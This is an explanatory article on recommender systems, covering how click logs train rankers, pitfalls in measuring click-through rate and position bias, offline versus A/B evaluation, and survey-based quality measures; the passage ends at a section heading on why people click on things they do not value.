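# Trade-offs between click-through rate, quality and fairness in recommender systems

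## How a recommender system learns from clicks

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders videos, news stories, products, songs, job adverts or other items for each user, usually from records of past behaviour. Shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems, and on many of these services people find most of what they watch or read through recommendations. Engineers train the systems mainly on clicks and similar behaviour, such as plays, replies and viewing time. The companies that run them say they also want the items to be good and the system to treat users and the makers of items fairly. These aims often align, since people do click on things they like, but when they conflict, someone has to decide which measure to act on.

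### From the catalogue to the log

A large service has too many items to examine each one closely on every visit, so it narrows them down in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the three usual stages: candidate generation picks a small subset from possibly billions of items, ranking scores that subset with a heavier model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue. Some systems add a quick scoring stage before ranking. In the advertising system that *OmniPreRank* (2026) describes, retrieval returns up to 16,000 adverts per request, and the quick scoring stage leaves at most 400 for the heavier model.

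Take one item: a post about repairing bicycles on the social network X, by someone the viewer does not follow. X (2026) has documented the path such a post takes into its "For You" feed. One model turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, a second model does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters then drop posts that are too old, that the viewer has already seen, or that come from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. For each survivor a ranking model predicts the probability of 15 different actions, among them a click, a like, a reply, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

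score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and replies carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The choice of weights can change the ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a click counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. The bicycle post has a 10% chance of a click, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A gossip teaser has a 20% chance of a click, 0.2% of a reply and 0.3% of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.07 and ranks below the bicycle post. If the weight of a click rises to 3, with the same model and the same posts, the bicycle post scores 0.35 and the teaser 0.47, so the teaser ranks first.

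After scoring, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one high in the list. It then takes the top of the list and runs a last check for spam and violent content. Suppose the bicycle post ranks fourth. Its appearance on the viewer's screen counts as one impression. The system logs the user, the post, its position, the time and whether the user clicked. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions.

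Clicks are easy to record, but a missing click is harder to interpret because the viewer may have disliked the post or closed the app before scrolling that far. To deal with this, the re-ranking model in *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) predicts separately whether the user will see a position and whether the user will click there, and it learns about clicks only from items the user saw. *A Multi-Source Ensemble Approach to Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a vacation-rental site that labels each property in its impression logs by what the traveller did over a following period, such as seven days. These actions include clicking, reaching the payment page, booking and cancelling.

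Disney+ trains its model without using non-clicks. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team uses a profile's first engagement with a title as a positive example and random titles from the catalogue as negatives. Joining the viewing logs to the impression logs would have cost too much at first, and random titles worked well in the team's trials. The drawback is that the model's output ranks titles but does not estimate how often people will click on them.

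The rows then become training data. For the ranking stage at Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's instant-delivery service, *GALA* (2026) reports 42 billion examples, with two months of logs for training and the next day for testing. Disney+ retrains its ranker frequently during the week. So the click on the bicycle post, or its absence, soon slightly influences which posts the system selects for everybody.

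### Why clicks became the usual signal

*Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop, describes how recommender systems moved from asking people for ratings to using records of their behaviour. GroupLens, built in the 1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

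Explicit opinions are still scarce. Workshop participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Users also rarely complain. In data on about 7,600 users, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Reporting took several steps in the interface, while skipping a bad video takes none. Surveys can cover almost any topic, but people tire of them, and those who answer differ from those who don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers and behavioural records as complements, since the answers are high-quality but few and the records are dense.

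Platforms combine clicks with other signals. They do this because a click records interest before the user has seen what is behind the headline. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between what users click and what they value. Meta describes more than 100 prediction models behind Facebook's Feed. Several predict the chance that a user will click on some part of a post, and one, trained on survey answers, predicts whether the user would find the post "worth your time".

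### The feedback loop and popularity bias

A recommender system partly determines its own training data, because it chooses which items people see, they can click only on those items, and their clicks train the next version. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists the distortions in this click data. Exposure bias means that a missing click may show only that the user never saw the item. Items near the top also get clicks because of their placement, which is called position bias.

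Chance alone can start the loop. In a simple example, two videos are equally good, and each would earn a click on 10% of impressions. The system shows each of them 20 times, and by luck one gets three clicks and the other gets one, so their estimated rates are 15% and 5%. A system that always picks the higher estimate then shows only the lucky video. After thousands of impressions, that video's estimate settles near the true 10%, which is still above 5%, and the other video gets no impressions that could correct its estimate. Real systems share information between similar items, and many set aside some impressions for exploration, but they are still subject to the same effect. It produces popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend popular items because more data exist about them.

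Khokher and colleagues built a ranker at Disney+ whose early versions had strong offline accuracy but showed the same small set of popular titles to nearly every profile. The team noticed this by looking at the recommendations. They then added a component that learns the effect of popularity separately from the user's taste, which spread recommendations over more titles.

The long-run effect of the feedback loop is harder to measure, since no platform will leave it alone for two years. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated it instead, starting from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers, letting simulated shoppers buy for two years and retraining the recommender every month. The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. For the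 worst of the eight algorithms tested, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they bought only recommended items. No real population follows recommendations that closely, so 0.95 is the upper end of the range. An older method, which recommends items similar to past purchases, concentrated demand much less, and in music data from Last.fm the effect was mild for every algorithm. Popularity bias is therefore a strong tendency, but its size depends on the algorithm and the catalogue.

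Missing data can make a model's predictions too low or too high. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that models may underestimate creators who have had little exposure. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found overestimates on Taobao's video feed. The ranker there scores hundreds of items per request, but it is trained overwhelmingly on the few that users saw. It predicted 14.7% more clicks than occurred for categories a user had not met recently, compared with 4.2% more for familiar categories. The researchers' explanation is that, without evidence about the user, the model falls back on the average of people who already like the category.

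A logged click rate is poor evidence of an item's appeal because it also depends on where, when and to whom the system showed the item, as *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out. The paper contrasts such logs with headline tests by the news site Upworthy, which randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article, so that a difference in clicks reflected the wording.

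Because early clicks lead to more exposure later, people have a reason to fake them. Faking clicks is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model does. It can be as simple as paying a click farm, or running bots, to click on one item until the recommender is retrained and ranks the item as popular.

### Engagement, quality and fairness

An engagement metric, such as click-through rate (CTR), counts what users do. It is closest to the platform's interest, because the platform earns nothing if everyone ignores the feed. A quality metric measures how good the recommended items are, for example by the share of surveyed users who say a post was worth their time, and it reflects the user's interest. A fairness metric measures how equally the system serves groups of users or how it divides exposure among items. Exposure metrics, such as the share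 of impressions that goes to new sellers, reflect the interest of the people who make the items.

The match is rough, because users also want something to click on, and a platform that bores them eventually loses them. No metric clearly represents the public, meaning everyone the service affects, whether or not they use it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, notes that critics have linked engagement-maximizing designs to harms ranging from disordered eating to extremist violence, and that legislators are paying attention. Such concerns appear on a dashboard only if someone builds them into a quality or fairness metric, for example by having raters judge the reliability of news.

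### Offline evaluation, A/B tests and holdbacks

The cheapest way to compare two versions of a recommender is offline evaluation, which needs no live users. Engineers hide part of a past log, train each version on the rest and check how high it ranks the items that people chose in the hidden part. A common score is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant items near the top. The feedback loop also weakens this method, because the log mostly records responses to items that an older system showed. If the new version ranks an excellent item first but users never saw that item, the usual procedure counts it as a miss.

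*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranked 45 model variants twice, once on ordinary sparse logs and once on much fuller feedback. It compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On film ratings from MovieLens, tau never rose above 0.43. On short-video data from KuaiRec, it was negative under every design tested, so the ordinary test tended to rank worse models higher. KuaiRec may be an unusually hard case, because it records watch time instead of ratings and the researchers could not split it by date. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025), however, found offline scores that tracked live sales at the German retailer OTTO. Offline evaluation is useful for discarding bad candidates, provided the platform has checked its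 own scores against live results.

An A/B test supplies those live results. The platform assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups over the same days. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered experts from 15 platforms and report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that services with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 or more experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months. However, *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison does. An offline comparison tests both algorithms on the same data, so some of the errors cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, which doesn't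 happen with two separate groups of users.

The other limit is time, though early and late effects usually point the same way. Sigerson and colleagues note that across 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The experts placed the exceptions in a few areas, including changes to content quality, which are central to the trade-off between clicks and quality.

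A holdback measures effects over a longer period. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* defines it as a long-running group of users who receive none of the changes the company ships, so that the company can compare the whole updated product with the old one instead of adding up the gains from separate tests. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* reports that many Facebook product teams hold back 1–5% of users for six months at a time. A holdback does not show which change helped or harmed the product, and its members go without the improvements.

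Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and pages that exist to carry adverts. Sigerson and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Suppose a two-week A/B test of a new ranking model ends with CTR up by 2% and the share of "worth your time" survey answers down by 1%. The model may have ranked more clickbait highly, or so few people may have answered the survey that the drop is noise. The new version may have drawn in occasional visitors, who click more and give lower ratings, without making any regular user worse off. Someone may also have filled the training log with fake clicks during the test. All of these could produce the same two numbers, so the platform needs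 more evidence to tell which happened and to decide whether to release the new version.

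## Measuring click-through rate

CTR is clicks divided by impressions, so it can rise even when people click less. Suppose a platform shows the old version of its recommender to 100,000 users and the new version to another 100,000. The old version gets 50,000 clicks from 1,000,000 impressions, a CTR of 5.0%. The new one gets 44,000 clicks from 800,000 impressions, a CTR of 5.5%. CTR is 10% higher with the new version, but clicks are 12% lower. Clicks per user equal impressions per user multiplied by CTR, so they fall from 10 × 5.0% = 0.50 to 8 × 5.5% = 0.44.

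A new version that only stopped showing the bottom of each list could produce these numbers. The 200,000 removed impressions would have earned 6,000 clicks, a below-average CTR of 3%, so removing them would raise the overall CTR without giving anyone a better recommendation. Alternatively, users may have found what they wanted sooner and left. CTR alone can't distinguish these cases, so analysts should at least report clicks per user beside it.

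### What counts as an impression

YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a video's thumbnail is on the screen for more than one second. It leaves out thumbnails on other websites, in emails and on the end screens inside its player. People can still start a video from those places, so a video may have more views than impressions, and dividing views by impressions does not give the CTR that YouTube reports. Counting every thumbnail the server sent would add impressions nobody saw, and CTR would fall without any change in users' behaviour.

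Measuring CTR also requires a rule for counting repeat views. If a viewer scrolls past the same thumbnail four times and clicks on the fifth showing, CTR is 20% when every showing counts and 100% when each pair of viewer and video counts once. Counting every showing reveals repeated recommendations, while counting pairs comes closer to measuring whether the viewer was ever interested. Repeat clicks raise a similar problem. *Confidence intervals for AB-test* (2015) starts from a version of CTR that scores each user 1 if they clicked and 0 if they didn't, and points out that in practice a user may click several times.

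Some feeds play videos automatically, so there is no click to count. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube Shorts has counted any start or replay as a view, with no minimum viewing time. YouTube keeps the older count as "engaged views". Shorts views from before and after that date are therefore different metrics. Instagram Reels also counts starts and replays, according to Tubefilter (2025).

CTR also depends on who sees the video. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos on YouTube have a CTR between 2% and 10%, and CTR naturally falls when a video gets many impressions on the home page. A video with few impressions has often reached only a loyal audience, so its CTR may drop because the recommender has started showing it to people outside that audience, which most creators want.

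### Pooling clicks or averaging users

Each user in an A/B test brings a batch of impressions. If user i has c clicks and n impressions, and there are N users, an analyst can combine the batches in two ways:

pooled CTR = Σ cᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

averaged CTR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Pooled CTR gives a user with 300 impressions ten times the weight of a user with 30. Averaged CTR gives them equal weight, which limits the influence of a bot that loads thousands of pages. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, report that the two sometimes pointed in opposite directions in eBay's tests. They illustrate this with an invented case that has one user from each of two segments:

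| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 1: clicks out of impressions | 200 of 300 (67%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Segment 2: clicks out of impressions | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Pooled CTR | 64% | 54% |
| Averaged CTR | 50% | 67% |

The new version has a higher CTR in both segments, but its pooled CTR is lower because most of its impressions went to the segment that clicks less. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Nie and colleagues recommend analysing the segments separately and monitoring whether the two versions receive different mixes of users and impressions. They consider both formulas legitimate but slightly prefer pooling for search experiments and averaging for advertising experiments.

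A user's impressions are not independent, since some people click often and others hardly ever. If a user has n impressions with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of that user's CTR is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the impressions were independent. For 20 impressions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the true margin of error is about 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence. An analyst who makes that assumption will mistake some noise for statistically significant differences.

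*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) avoids this by treating CTR as clicks per user divided by page views per user. The delta method then approximates the variance of this ratio from the variances of the numerator and denominator and their covariance. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) also describes a shortcut that replaces the ratio with clicks − c × impressions, where c is a fixed number. If c is the old version's CTR, the new version in the opening example scores 44,000 − 0.05 × 800,000 = +4,000. The score is positive, consistent with the rise in CTR, and an analyst can run an ordinary test on the users' individual scores.

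### Correcting for position

The standard correction for position bias splits the chance of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(position seen) × P(click if seen)

Suppose everyone sees position 1 and a quarter of users see position 5. The system shows one video 1,000 times in each position:

| | Video A, position 1 | Video B, position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Observed CTR | 10% | 4% |
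| Chance that the position was seen | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each click (1 ÷ chance) | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 160 |
| Corrected CTR | 10% | 16% |

People saw video B in about 250 of its 1,000 showings, so its 40 clicks amount to a click-through rate of 16% when it was seen. By this estimate, video B is the more appealing video, but a recommender trained on raw clicks would keep it near the bottom.

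A platform can estimate how often people see each position by swapping items at random in a small share of visits. If the same items get a quarter as many clicks in position 5 as in position 1, the chance that people see an item in position 5 is 0.25, assuming that position affects only whether people see the item. The corrected CTR depends heavily on this estimate. If the platform had estimated 0.5, video B's corrected CTR would be 8%, below video A's. The correction also amplifies noise, because one stray click on video B counts four times.

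The formula also treats every item separately. *RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) points out that people click less on lists of near-identical items, and that a less attractive item can make a similar one beside it look better. Weighting by position does not correct for either effect.

### Predicted CTR

Observed CTR describes past impressions. The ranking score uses predicted CTR, which is the model's estimate of the chance of a click on one particular impression. Engineers check these estimates with log loss, AUC and calibration.

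Log loss penalizes confident mistakes. With y = 1 for a click, y = 0 for no click, and p for the predicted chance:

log loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A prediction of 10% has a log loss of 2.30 if the user clicks and 0.11 if not, and a lower average is better. The average also depends on how rare clicks are. On a feed with a CTR of 5%, a useless model that always predicts 5% has an average log loss of 0.20, so a model's log loss is only meaningful when compared with that baseline.

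AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked impression has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration compares predicted click rates with actual ones, for example by dividing the number of clicks the model predicted by the number that occurred. This ratio should be 1.

A model can have a good AUC and bad calibration. If it doubles all its click predictions, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the ranking can change because the ranking score also includes other actions. In the earlier example with the bicycle post and the gossip teaser, doubling the predicted clicks moves the scores from 0.15 and 0.07 to 0.25 and 0.27, so the teaser ranks above the post. Calibration can also differ between groups of items. For example, the ranker on Taobao's video feed overpredicted clicks far more in categories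 that were new to the user, so an overall figure would have hidden much of the problem.

### Offline stand-ins for CTR

Offline evaluation replaces CTR with scores computed on the hidden part of the log. For example, a user might have chosen four videos in that part. The recommender lists five videos, and two of the user's choices appear in positions 1 and 4.

| Metric | Formula for a list of k items | This user |
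|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 if the list has at least one chosen item, otherwise 0, averaged over users | 1 |
| Precision | chosen items in the list ÷ k | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Recall | chosen items in the list ÷ all chosen items | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.44 |
| NDCG | DCG ÷ DCG of the best possible order | 1.43 ÷ 2.56 = 0.56 |

DCG, the quantity inside NDCG, adds up the value of each item and discounts it by position:

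DCG = Σ (2^relevance − 1) ÷ log₂(1 + position)

If a chosen video has a relevance of 1 and any other video has a relevance of 0, the chosen videos in positions 1 and 4 add 1 and 0.43 to the DCG. The best possible order has all four chosen videos at the top and a DCG of 2.56. If the recommender moves the video in position 4 up to position 2, NDCG rises to 0.64 and the other metrics don't change. Papers usually write the length of the list after an @ sign, as in NDCG@10.

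### Why an offline gain may not raise live CTR

None of these scores counts impressions or new clicks. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) compared trained neural models with a simple method that ranks news articles by their recency and their similarity to what the reader has read. The simple method had the best AUC and NDCG on logs from the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet. But in a six-day live test there in November 2024, its CTR was 4.19%, against 4.33% for the strongest neural model. The difference is small, but with about 1.6 million impressions for each method, it is more than three standard errors. Despite their similar CTRs, the two methods made very different recommendations. The simple method gave 47% of its top five places to the news category, compared with 21% for the neural model.

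Part of the problem is that the log is biased towards items that an older system showed. Parajuli and colleagues found that the best model on their fuller film data never ranked above 23rd in any of the ordinary tests they tried. A platform that chose the top model in an ordinary test would probably have rejected that one.

NDCG also adds up items one at a time, whereas people respond to the whole list. Bhatt and colleagues had a language model simulate a shopper deciding whether to buy anything from a list of products. The logged order had the highest NDCG, 0.496, and led to a purchase 49.7% of the time. Their own ranker, which learns to predict whether the list as a whole will succeed, had a lower NDCG, 0.401, but a higher purchase rate, 56.1%. This demonstrates the mechanism more than it shows how real shoppers behave, because the researchers told the language model which biases to imitate.

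Offline tests may also sample unrepresentative users. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) tested two methods that make lists more varied. The offline test predicted some loss of relevance, but in the live test CTR fell by about 37% under one method and 46% under the other. The offline sample consisted of 10,000 mostly active users, while the live test included all users, which the paper gives as one possible reason for the discrepancy.

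Other platforms have found offline scores that predict live results. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which describes a ranker for an on-demand delivery service, reports that offline gains from the service's earlier rankers had consistently led to live gains. The offline score was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 ÷ the position of the first correct item. The first version of the new ranker then raised first-time orders from a store by 5.5% and overall conversion by 0.16%.

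*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* directly measured how an offline score relates to online CTR at OTTO. The researchers trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and gave each of five user groups a different setting. Over two weeks and 26.5 million impressions, a 1% gain in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% gain in CTR and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order, although total sales rose. This is a good way to validate an offline score, but the 0.9% figure is specific to OTTO and that model, so other platforms have to measure their own.

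### Long clicks, watch time and YouTube's change in 2012

CTR gives the same credit to a click that the user regrets after two seconds and to one that leads to an hour of viewing. Deeper engagement metrics look at what follows:

long-click rate = clicks followed by at least T seconds of use ÷ impressions

watch time per impression = CTR × average watch time per click

plays per visit = plays ÷ visits

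A misleading thumbnail with a CTR of 8% and 20 seconds of viewing per click averages 1.6 seconds of viewing per impression. An accurate thumbnail with a CTR of 4% and three minutes per click averages 7.2 seconds. Metrics based on viewing time have their own distortions. If a click must lead to at least 30 seconds of viewing to count as a success, a user who finds an answer in 20 seconds counts as a failure. Total watch time favors long videos because they can be watched for longer.

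YouTube made this change publicly. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, the system was maximizing views. Goodrow later gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. A user searching for footage of a fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try more videos, and the system counted each view as a success even when the video disappointed the user.

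In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that watch time would become the leading signal for recommendations, with clicks still playing a part. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, and creators who had relied on misleading videos called to complain that something was broken. According to Business Insider, just as many people kept visiting and watch time rose. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year before, though other changes to the site during that year may account for some of the increase.

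YouTube also had a commercial reason, since longer viewing leaves room for more adverts. It said it now also favoured videos that led people to watch more of the videos that followed, and warned creators that making videos shorter or longer to suit the algorithm might backfire. It then extended the change to search, and summed up its experiments there as "less clicking, more watching". Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes the result as fewer clicks in the short term and better retention in the long term.

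Watch time turned out to have a flaw similar to that of clicks, because people also regret some of what they watch to the end. YouTube has since added surveys, likes, dislikes and shares to its signals.

### What platforms reported in 2025 and 2026

CTR is still used, but rarely alone. Shops and advertising systems tend to measure it alongside what happens after the click. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026), from Walmart's sponsored search team, used NDCG@10 offline and, in the live test, measured CTR, advertising spend, revenue per click and the share of clicks that led to a purchase. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026), on a shopping search engine, chose models by NDCG@8 but based its conclusions on live CTR, additions to the basket and purchases, after filtering out bot traffic.

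A team that tracks only CTR can miss an improvement that the extra metrics would show. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) reports live tests of a shopping recommender on several parts of a site. On the feeds and homepage sections, the share of users who went on to buy rose by 1.6% to 4.4%, while user-level CTR barely changed.

For video products, viewing time is usually the main metric. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) reports a two-week test in which total view time rose by 0.33%, likes by 3.25% and shares by 16.26%. The closest metric to CTR, clicks to open an item in full screen, rose by 0.38%. The paper also reports that the number of items shown fell by 0.24%, so the gains did not come from showing more items.

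## Measuring quality

Platforms measure quality in several ways, which can give the same item different scores. If a well-made video claims that a vitamin cures diabetes, trained raters would score it low because the claim is false. But a viewer who believes the claim may watch to the end, say in a survey that the video was worth their time, and come back for more.

| Measure | Procedure | Cost | Typical error |
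|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | People score items against written rules | High, so few items get a score | Raters disagree with each other |
| Source reliability | Each item gets its publisher's score | Low per item | Good and bad items from one publisher score the same |
| User survey | A sample of viewers answers a question about an item | Interrupts users | Few answer, and wording changes the answers |
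| Explicit feedback | Users press like, hide or "not interested" | Very low | A small minority gives most of it |
| Completion | Plays that reach the end ÷ plays started | Very low | Favours short videos |
| Retention | Users who come back after a set time ÷ all users at the start | Long tests on many users | Cannot credit a single item |

### Raters and source scores

Platforms rely mostly on subject experts, such as journalists, and on trained, paid raters to judge whether content is misleading, according to *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022). Google's written guide for rating search results is about 200 pages long, the researcher Jonathan Stray said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*.

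The rating form also affects the scores. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), raters scored how misleading a news item was on a seven-point scale. They also answered a separate question about how much harm would follow if people were misinformed about the topic. The researchers feared that without this question, some raters would score false stories about trivial topics more leniently and others would not. Raters made better judgments with less partisan bias when they looked at evidence first, but doing so takes longer.

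Raters still disagree, and raw agreement hides how much. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of items and agree on 84% of them. If they rated at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Experts often disagree when they judge quality. In *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024), experts rated corrections of social media posts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.41 and 0.51 for overall quality and informativeness, and between 0.28 and 0.40 for most other criteria. It reached 0.79 only for whether the references could be opened. Some disagreement comes from differences in training. Bhuiyan (2020) found in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*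 that experts in journalism and in science apply different criteria to the same news.

Scoring publishers takes less work than scoring articles, but a false story in a reputable newspaper gets the newspaper's good score. The University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility built the Iffy Quotient, which tracks how much Facebook and Twitter amplify sites that often publish misinformation. The Center chose the word "iffy" to admit that its criteria are imprecise and its judgements fallible. Still, *Remove, Reduce, Inform* cites a study in which Democratic and Republican crowd workers largely agreed on which news sources were mainstream and which were hyper-partisan or fake.

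### Hides, completion and retention

A hide button lets users reject an item with one tap. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a leaked Facebook analysis from 2022 in which people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook used taps on the small X in the corner of posts to predict dislikes and ranked posts lower accordingly, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common. Some users hide or report posts so that fewer other people see them, so platforms may cap the effect of these signals.

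Likes are more common but harder to interpret. Meta notes that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. Other people can see a like, so a user may give one as a courtesy to a friend.

Completion rates should be compared between videos of similar length. If 70% of viewers finish a ten-second clip and 30% finish a ten-minute lecture, the lecture may well be the better video. Completion is also a poor measure of quality when videos play automatically on a phone nobody is watching.

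Retention comes closest to showing whether people find the whole service worth using, but it is hard to measure precisely. If 60% of users normally return after four weeks, an A/B test needs about 3.8 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60.1%.

### Turning survey answers into a score for every item

Platforms can use surveys to ask users about quality directly, but surveys cover very few impressions. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the short-video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model to predict how each user would answer the survey for each item.

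The platform first has to decide when to survey viewers. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video. This ensures that respondents have seen some of the video, but it leaves out people who swiped away at once and were probably the least satisfied. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes surveys at Meta that appear at random, including after skipped videos.

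Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers as training labels. Each day, thousands of people rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model on them. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, so it mostly has to learn how likes, viewing time and other behaviour relate to the answers. Users agreed with 48.3% of the good matches that Meta's older rule identified and 63.2% of those that the new model identified.

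Predictions for individual users remain rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve the average quality of a feed over millions of impressions.

Before using the model, engineers check its calibration on answers held out of training. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok found in *USM* that their first model overpredicted survey reports of sexual content by 14.7%.

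Finally, the platform multiplies the prediction by a weight and adds it to the ranking score. In the earlier example, a high weight on clicks put the gossip teaser (0.47) above the bicycle post (0.35). Suppose the survey model predicts that 70% of viewers would call the bicycle post worth their time, against 30% for the teaser. With a weight of 0.5, the bicycle post scores 0.70 and the teaser 0.62, so the bicycle post ranks first. If the model overestimated the teaser's share at 50%, the teaser would score 0.72 and remain first.

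Bakhshi and colleagues limit the damage from such errors by adjusting a video's score only when the prediction is clear. They raise the score if the predicted chance of a good answer is above 76%, lower it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

### Non-response and question wording

The average opinion of all users depends mostly on people who never answer:

true average = response rate × respondents' average + (1 − response rate) × non-respondents' average

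*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside a product. At that rate, if 74% of respondents but 54% of non-respondents are satisfied, the satisfaction rate among everyone invited to the survey is 54.1%. Collecting more answers at the same response rate would make the 74% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 54.1%.

The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a platform shows a survey to 5,000 frequent and 5,000 occasional users:

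| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 (4%) | 50 (1%) |
| Satisfied | 160 | 25 |
| Weight of each answer (1 ÷ response rate) | 25 | 100 |

Weighting lowers the satisfaction rate from 74% (185 of 250 respondents) to 65%. Yu and colleagues use a model to predict each user's chance of answering and weight the training data in the same way. This cut the excess in predicted reports of sexual content from 14.7% to 2.3%, but the improved model still predicted 46% too few reports among the quarter of users least likely to answer.

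Weighting assumes that people who answer are about as satisfied as similar people who don't. This may be false, since some people may not answer because they are dissatisfied. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer the missing ratings for a customer chat service and concluded that most non-respondents were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who answered. Weighting also doesn't correct for random answers.

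The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube tried to spread out the answers with options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

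Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They tested whether the answers to each question helped predict if a user would return the next day, beyond what the platform already knew about the user's behaviour. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not help, and neither did answers to the question about interests. Answers about how likely users were to return for more posts like this one raised the accuracy of the prediction from 78% to 83%. That question is close to the outcome being predicted, so the answers may partly reflect how attached people are to the app rather than what they thought of the video.

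### Why people click on things they don't value

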